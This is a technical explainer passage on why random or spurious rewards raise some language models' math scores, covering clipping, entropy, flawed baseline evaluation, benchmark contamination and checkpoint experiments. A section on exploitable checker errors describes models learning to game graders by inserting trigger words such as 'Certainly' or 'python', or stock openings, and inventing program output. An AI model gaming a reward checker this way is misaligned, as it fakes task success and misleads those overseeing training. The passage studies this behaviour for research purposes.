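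At the first update, the live model and the frozen copy are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. From the second update on, earlier updates may have pushed some tokens' ratios past a clipping limit. The table shows what happens then if a coin toss decides the reward, which makes positive and negative advantages equally likely.

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect |
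|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the token | Ignored | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the token | Lowers the token | None |
| Above 1.2 | Ignored | Lowers the token | Down |

Clipping therefore tends to return a token to its earlier probability. That alone would favor neither common nor rare tokens, but the limits are ratios to the earlier probability, so clipping affects the two differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A token at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise.

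The effect is easier to see in logits. Suppose random updates move a token's logit up and down by equal amounts. The next table shows how far the logit has to move to reach each limit.

| Starting probability | Rise to the upper limit | Fall to the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | never | 1.25 |

A rare token reaches the upper limit first. After that, updates can lower its probability but not raise it, so on average it becomes rarer. A common token reaches the lower limit first, so the opposite happens and it becomes more common. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already prefers, including code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For a choice that the model makes 65% of the time, the two limits are almost equally far away, so the effect would need many updates to build up.

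### Runs without clipping

If clipping causes the gain, removing it should remove the gain. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways: deleting the rule from the program, using all 1,024 rollouts in a single update, or sampling only 128 rollouts per batch. In the second and third versions, the program makes one update per batch, so the ratios stay at 1 and nothing is clipped.

With clipping, random rewards made the model more confident in its tokens, increased its use of code and raised its score by about 21 points. None of the three versions without clipping reliably improved the score. But when the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds, the runs with the clipping rule removed varied greatly, and some ended with high scores. The single-update runs varied less, but they made one update per step instead of eight, so in 200 steps they made only as many updates as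 ordinary training makes in 25. That may be too few to show a slow gain.

In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. They present clipping as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They trained the same model on the same data, with nearly the same settings, in several independent runs. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping also affected only about 0.1% of tokens, or about four in a response of 4,096.

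They support this with a bound. For their settings, the ordinary part of the training objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal.

The bound is only about size, however, and under random rewards the ordinary part is noise that averages to zero. If the correction were 1/17 as large but always pointed the same way, its total would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the total noise would grow only with the square root of that number. The two totals would be equal after 17², or 289, updates, which ordinary training makes in about 36 batches. The bound is a minimum, so the real correction may be much smaller, but the calculation doesn't rule out the clipping explanation.

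The repeated runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation. Both groups saw at least some runs without clipping succeed, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain. The groups disagree about how reliably training with clipping succeeds, and the reason is unclear. Chen and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to its prompt and say that the earlier experiments left out the instruction to put the answer in a box, but the default prompt listed in *Spurious Rewards* includes it.

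A third group, Oertell and colleagues, found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and could make reasoning worse. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's group used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size, different questions and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, so its results aren't directly comparable.

### Entropy and model strength

Chen and colleagues give clipping a different role. In their runs with random rewards, clipping steadily lowered the model's entropy, making its choices less varied, while entropy rose without clipping.

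They explain the rise with the example of a model choosing between two options. If the model picks each about half the time, a random push toward either one makes the choice less even, which lowers entropy. If it picks one option more than 82.4% of the time, random pushes raise entropy on average. Many token choices are at least that lopsided.

Lower entropy can improve pass@1 when a model's most common answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, shifting more probability to that answer could raise its success rate to 90%. If its most common answer is wrong, the same change lowers its success rate. This would explain why random rewards help on easy questions, but lower entropy can't be the only cause, because scores also improved in runs where entropy rose.

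Question difficulty mattered in their experiments. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems instead of the easier mixture, its score fluctuated without improving much. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved early in training on the same problems. On the easier mixture, the Llama model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, then collapsed around step 150 when its updates became too large. With clipping, it gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less.

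The Llama result shows the effect isn't confined to Qwen models. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought, and the experiment limited it to 8,192 tokens. If some responses were cut off at that limit, learning to write shorter ones could have raised its score without improving its reasoning.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They measure damage as the total advantage that correct rollouts should have received minus the total they did receive. For a group of G rollouts with c correct, the average damage is c(G − c)/G. In a group of 16, this is 4 if 8 rollouts are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The damage also varies less with 14 correct, which fits their observation that training is smoother for models that start with high scores.

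This doesn't explain why scores rise. With accurate rewards, the c correct rollouts out of G would have received c(G − c)/G in total, and random rewards remove that whole signal on average, however strong the model is. Strong models lose less because they had less to gain from the question. The formula is also symmetric, so a weak model with two correct rollouts out of 16 suffers the same average damage, 1.75, as a strong model with 14, yet the theory predicts that only the strong model should benefit.

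### Starting scores that were too low

Part of the gain may come from how the models were tested. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their starting scores with Qwen's official results and a standardized evaluation. They found that most of the papers reported scores for the untrained models that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model once the untrained model was tested properly. A different prompt, a higher token limit, a better sampling temperature or a more forgiving way of reading answers could recover the lost points without any training. Some of Qwen's official scores came from prompts with worked examples, so the comparison isn't fully fair, as Chandak, Goel and Prabhu acknowledge.

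Shao and colleagues reported the same sensitivity themselves. They tested untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers the checker could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From another evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From another training study | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

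Training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, only two points above what the untrained model scored with the placeholder text. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, nearly ten points above that untrained score. The researchers had picked the placeholder text at random, and other randomly picked texts didn't always help. But an ordinary prompt from another study produced a gain of 13.8 points without training, compared with 21.4 from random rewards.

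With the default prompt, the checker couldn't read a fifth of the answers. If those had been right as often as the others, making them readable would have added about 13 points, close to the gain from the format reward. Readability doesn't explain every difference in score, because the "Math Problem:" prompt gave a better score with fewer readable answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found a similar problem with the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Random rewards mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without the template.

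Given the low starting scores, the gain seems to reflect fewer unreadable or repetitive answers more than better mathematics. The low scores don't explain how the training reduced such answers, but biased or random updates could more plausibly disrupt a bad habit than teach mathematics. Shao and colleagues likewise write in their revised abstract that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that other researchers include such rewards as a control and test several model families.

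### Checker errors that a model can exploit

Real checkers also make mistakes, and a coin toss is the extreme case of a checker whose mistakes are random. Suppose a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, whatever else the rollouts contain. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. Gupta and Joshi explain that the learning signal shrinks by the factor

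J = 1 − f − m

A checker's J is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, so learning is slower but goes in the right direction. A coin toss accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its J is zero.

In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. It learned nothing when half were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

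Systematic errors follow a pattern in the response that a model can learn. Suppose a model writes code in 5% of its rollouts, and 10% of those rollouts are right, compared with 60% of the others. The table shows the advantage of writing code under four checkers.

| Checker | Average reward with code | Overall average reward | Advantage of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.575 | −0.475 |
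| Accepts 10.6% of wrong answers at random | 0.195 | 0.62 | −0.425 |
| Accepts every response with code | 1.00 | 0.62 | +0.38 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers with code | 0.55 | 0.598 | −0.048 |

The second and third checkers accept the same number of wrong answers. Training still discourages code under the second, but encourages it under the third because a bad choice now receives real positive credit. This doesn't require a bias in the update rule. The fourth checker's errors are too rare to make code worthwhile.

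In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with errors planted in an otherwise accurate checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50. The rollouts in a group then no longer differed in reward, and learning stopped. The same happened when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy then leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

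When the checker accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models wrote programs and made up the output instead of just adding the word to a good solution. For the sum above, the made-up output was −33.054 instead of 79.637. Writing programs had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it hurt these models' accuracy because they couldn't predict what their programs would print.

The overall error rate at the start of training poorly predicts such outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the size of the loss in these experiments followed the product of the trigger's advantage and how often the model used the trigger at the start. The same two factors determine the expected push on any choice.

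Language models that act as checkers have shown similar weaknesses. In one study in the survey, a judge accepted stock openings as solutions, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, which is less dangerous. But Gupta and Joshi note that what counts as a false acceptance depends on the goal. If the goal is valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false acceptance. The checker then makes a systematic error in favor of any shortcut that often produces such answers, even when it judges every final answer correctly.

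## What the starting model contributes under random rewards

Two other explanations for the gains from random rewards concern the starting model rather than the update rule. One is that the model memorized the test problems and their answers during pretraining, so almost any further training helps it recall them. The other is that the model has skills it rarely uses, and random updates can lead it to use them more often, even on problems it has never seen.

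### Finishing a problem from its opening words

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training text included its problems. Researchers who can't search that text have to test indirectly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 problem about when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B continued the same words with a different question, about divisors.

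The table shows how often two models completed a problem exactly after seeing 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

A model can sometimes complete a problem's text correctly without having been trained on it, but Llama's results suggest this is uncommon. Qwen completed none of the problems from the two newest tests, which is consistent with its training data including only the older ones.

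Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the text. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, it scored 49.4% with the full problems. The prompts were different, but the comparison suggests that the model could already produce many correct answers that the usual prompt didn't bring out.

### Newly generated arithmetic

To find out whether random rewards work without memorized answers, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. One of its expressions is

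45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which equals about 8,586.0004. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps and, in separate runs, on 700 with ten steps. In each case they kept another 300 for testing.

With correct rewards, the score rose steadily and passed the model's best score in 16 attempts before training. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any gains were marginal and faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical strength.

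The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The model rarely got the long decimals exactly right, so the researchers replaced the usual score of 1 or 0 with a graded one. For an answer a and a reference b, the reward was

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. For the expression above, a model that ignored the division entirely and answered 8,586 would earn 0.9998. Correct rewards therefore gave the model more information than a right-or-wrong score would have, and part of the improvement may have come from closer approximations.

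The need for a graded score also shows that the model rarely got this task exactly right. If random rewards help only when a model can often reach the right answer within a few attempts, they would fail here with or without contamination. Distinguishing the two explanations requires new problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

The researchers also compared the wording of each model's responses before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical text. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They interpret the high overlap as recall. However, long calculations with different intermediate numbers will overlap less than solutions written in words, regardless of recall, and the MATH-500 overlap was nearly as high (0.56) after training with correct rewards.

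### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured perplexity over 150 steps of training on wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text rose, meaning the model assigned higher probability to the answers even as it got worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

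They then compared the base model with its trained version, layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. They ran the base model but replaced one part's output with that of the same part in the trained model, a technique called activation patching. If the base model then gives the trained model's correct answer, that part carries information that matters for the answer.

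Replacing MLP outputs recovered far more correct answers than replacing attention outputs. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, replacing outputs recovered almost nothing. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorized answer and that layers 21 onward adapt the network's internal state to that answer.

The evidence for this exact location is limited. Recovery was also high in earlier layers, so the choice of layers 18 to 20 is based on two other observations. Recovery dropped after them, and a second measure, how much each layer's MLP weights affect the output, began to rise there.

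Yan and colleagues also intervened on the MLPs in these layers. In a common description of an MLP, each neuron has a key, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value, which it adds to the computation when active. They scaled the keys of selected neurons up or down, and report that this could raise or lower performance on contaminated tests and could remove the gains there while leaving general reasoning intact. This is good evidence that the gains depend on these neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons hold memorized answers.

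The weakest part of the argument is the choice of questions. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. But training could also cause that change just by making the answer readable or stopping the model from repeating itself. They also treated Minerva as contaminated, partly because scores on it changed so much, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of Minerva problems in the earlier test.

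Yan and colleagues accept that memorization doesn't explain every gain. LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that training improved the format of the answers or brought out abilities the model already had.

### Fit between the model and the task

*Mirage or Method?* tested random rewards on problems that the models could often solve but that showed no sign of contamination. It used pass@k to measure how well a model fits a task. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B fits mathematics well and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not, but both fit the Operation and Counterfactual parts of the KOR-Bench reasoning test. When the researchers gave the models 40%, 60% or 80% of each Operation problem, neither model completed any of them exactly.

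The table shows the starting score and the change in percentage points after training with three kinds of reward.

| Model and test | Fit | Start | Correct | Random | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8% | +30.2 | +16.7 | +14.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2% | +55.2 | +26.4 | +10.0 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2% | +62.4 | +13.6 | +4.4 |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4% | +15.6 | +8.8 | +8.4 |
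| Llama, Counterfactual | Strong | 86.4% | +2.4 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5% | +6.1 | −5.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | Weak | 1.5% | +41.1 | +8.7 | 0 |
| Qwen, Cipher | Weak | 4.8% | +15.6 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Qwen's gain of 26.4 points on Operation is hard to attribute to contamination. Correct rewards also helped where the model fit the task poorly, while random rewards usually did not. One exception was SynLogic, where Qwen started at 1.5% and gained 8.7 points from random rewards.

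Random rewards raised Llama's score on Operation by 8.8 points, but a reward for format alone raised it by 8.4, so the model may only have learned to present its answers properly. Format accounts for less than half of Qwen's gain.

Fit predicts fairly well which rewards will work, but it doesn't explain how random rewards make a model better at a task it can already do.

### Two checkpoints trained on the same rollouts

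Comparing Qwen with Llama leaves many differences uncontrolled, including their training text. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints, or versions saved at different points in training, of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web, then trained it further on a smaller, more selective mixture, a stage called mid-training.

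Mao and colleagues wanted to measure what they call reachability, the highest average score that further training can produce from a given checkpoint within a fixed budget and using only permitted methods. Correct rewards can teach the model the task, so a gain from them may not show what it could already nearly do. Random rewards avoid this problem. The paper's proof compares two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Neither run uses its key, so both make identical updates, and any average gain must come without feedback about which answers are right.

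The proof doesn't cover the best result among several runs, because finding the best run requires the answer key. Choosing one of 16 runs can add as much as four bits of information about the answers, and one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

In the main experiment, the earlier checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the later one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on each set with the same coin-toss rewards. They did 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination of checkpoint and rollout set, and tested the results on 200 grade-school arithmetic problems. The last column counts the runs that ended above and below their starting score.

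| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Start | Best run | Mean gain | Rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 | 8 / 7 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 | 6 / 9 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 | 12 / 4 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 | 13 / 2 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average, whichever rollouts the researchers used. The theory that random rewards do less damage to stronger models can't explain this, because both checkpoints trained on the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards. Clipping can't explain it either, because this experiment didn't use it.

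Memorized answers are also unlikely to explain the gains. The researchers generated the arithmetic problems from templates, so the model probably hadn't seen these exact questions with their answers. But it had seen many like them, since mid-training included the GSM8K training problems and other material in the same style. The training and test problems could also share templates. Familiarity with this kind of problem can therefore still explain the gains.

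### Lucky runs or a real tendency

The run that reached 80% was atypical. The 16 runs in its group gained an average of 4.5 points, but without that run the average would have been 0.4. Nine of the 16 ended below their starting score. These results look more like large random swings than a tendency to improve.

A low starting score can turn such swings into an average gain. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. If one run in five gained 60 points and the others each lost 5, the mean would rise by 8 points even though most runs got worse. In a related mathematical argument, Mao and colleagues argue that random updates that cancel out on average can still change average behavior, because performance doesn't respond equally to updates in opposite directions.

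The later checkpoint trained on its own rollouts gives stronger evidence of a real tendency. Thirteen runs improved and two got worse, and if both outcomes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Six runs improved by more than 10 points, so the gain didn't depend on one exceptional run.

It is less certain that the later checkpoint gains more than the earlier one. With the later checkpoint's rollouts, it gained more in 11 of the 16 pairs of runs, which could easily happen by chance. Its mean advantage was 10.7 points (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0).

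Only one of the researchers' six preplanned tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that with the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint's score changed by an average of 13.6 points, up or down, compared with 1.8 for the earlier checkpoint. Part of this difference is expected, because the earlier checkpoint's score could fall by only 2.5 points.

Another problem is that some models answered the question, then invented and answered another one, so the scoring program could pick up the wrong number. The researchers also tried a rule that ignored everything after the start of an invented question. The next table shows mean scores under this rule.

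| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 41.5% | 28.8% |
| Earlier | Later | 14.5% | 38.4% |
| Later | Earlier | 41.5% | 21.2% |
| Later | Later | 14.5% | 39.3% |

Under the second rule, the checkpoints still respond differently, and the contrast is sharper, as the earlier one gets worse and the later one improves. But the earlier checkpoint starts far ahead, and random rewards only bring the later one to about the level where the earlier one began. The later checkpoint may therefore have improved by recovering an ability, or a way of presenting answers, that the earlier one already had. The researchers had not validated this rule, so the results under it don't establish which checkpoint was better at arithmetic.

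### Training on meaningless questions

If random rewards bring out existing skills, the training problems may not need to make sense. Mao and colleagues tested this on an OLMo-2 checkpoint taken 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which started at 20.5% accuracy. In one version, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, and the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". In the other, they replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. They ran each version 32 times and always tested on real arithmetic problems.

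| Training prompt | Best run | Mean score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with the instruction | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Random tokens only | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Real problems with the instruction | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

Large gains occurred only when the prompt included the instruction, but they were rare, and the mean score fell. The clearest difference is that scores moved by more than 10 points, up or down, in half of the runs with the instruction and in none without it. The difference in large gains alone, four runs compared with none, could be due to chance.

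A likely reason is that the instruction makes the model write something like a solution even when there is no problem to solve. The random rewards then change its mathematical habits, for better or worse. Without the instruction, the model probably writes other kinds of text, so the updates barely affect how it solves arithmetic problems. Real problems did no better than random tokens, which is further evidence that these runs weren't learning from the content of the questions.

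Results for other models were broadly similar, though each version had only eight runs. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B runs ended between 0% and 91.5%, and four gained more than 10 points. Without it, all eight runs stayed between 43% and 51%, close to the starting score. One Llama-3.1-8B run with the instruction reached 64%, but three collapsed and the mean fell. The two versions also used slightly different sets of random tokens, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

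Mao and colleagues report that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also found that the prompts matter. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math improved when it trained on mathematics problems, but when it trained on ordinary chat messages, it improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

### Three stages of pretraining

Mao and colleagues also trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints, each now on its own rollouts. They ran each checkpoint four times with correct rewards and eight times with random rewards. They describe three stages, and the table shows one checkpoint for each.

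| Stage | Checkpoint | Start | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |

A dormant model improves with neither correct nor random rewards, a receptive one improves only with correct rewards, and an autodidactic (self-taught) one improves even with random rewards.

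The change from dormant to receptive is well supported, since correct rewards usually produced large gains by the end of pretraining. In between, a checkpoint's starting score did not reliably predict how much it would improve. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%, but correct rewards raised their mean scores to about 5% and 31%, respectively. The two may already have differed in ways not reflected in the starting score, which was based on one answer per question and depended on how the program read that answer.

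The evidence for a self-taught stage is much weaker. The gain of 26.8 points is the largest among 12 mid-training checkpoints. It is also uncertain, because it averages eight runs that ended between 2.5% and 77.5%, with a standard error of about 12 points. Across all 12 checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards was 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 at the receptive checkpoint in the table. Of the 96 runs, 39 ended above their starting score and 56 below.

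Mid-training made high scores possible. None of the 200 random-reward runs that started from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or more, but 15 of the 96 that started from mid-training checkpoints did. Another 20 reached 50% but ended below it. Random updates could evidently bring out the skill, but nothing maintained it because the reward gave no feedback about which answers were right.

Other models partly followed the same order. For OLMo-3-7B, random rewards raised the mean score from 30% to 48% at a late mid-training checkpoint but lowered it at an early one. Of four SmolLM2-1.7B checkpoints, only the last improved substantially with correct rewards, and none did with random ones. On puzzles that required looking up invented facts, OLMo-2 could already learn from correct rewards at 462 billion tokens, so whether a checkpoint is dormant or receptive can depend on the task.

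### Random rewards as a control

Gupta and Joshi regard the cause of the gains from random rewards as unresolved. Researchers can still measure how much correct rewards add by repeating the same training with rewards assigned by coin toss and testing both models on problems newer than the base model. Neither model can recall the answers to such new problems, and the gain under coin-toss rewards is the part that needs no information about correctness.

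Studies need both uncontaminated problems and a comparison with random rewards. On the uncontaminated Operation problems, Qwen2.5-7B gained 55.2 points from correct rewards and 26.4 from random ones. Without the random-reward comparison, researchers would attribute the whole 55.2-point gain to learning which answers were right. On an old test such as MATH-500, even this comparison wouldn't show whether correct rewards had improved the model's reasoning or its recall.

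The gains from correct and random rewards should appear side by side, because the difference between them can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 6.1 points on MATH-500 from correct rewards and lost 5.7 from random ones. The difference of 11.8 points is almost twice the gain from correct rewards, because random rewards made the model worse.

A fair comparison also changes only the reward. In Mao and colleagues' checkpoint study, the runs with random rewards had an extra term in the training objective that the runs with correct rewards lacked. Their runs also varied widely, so the comparison should use the mean of several runs.

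Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing a reward for format alone and, like Shao and colleagues, testing more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.
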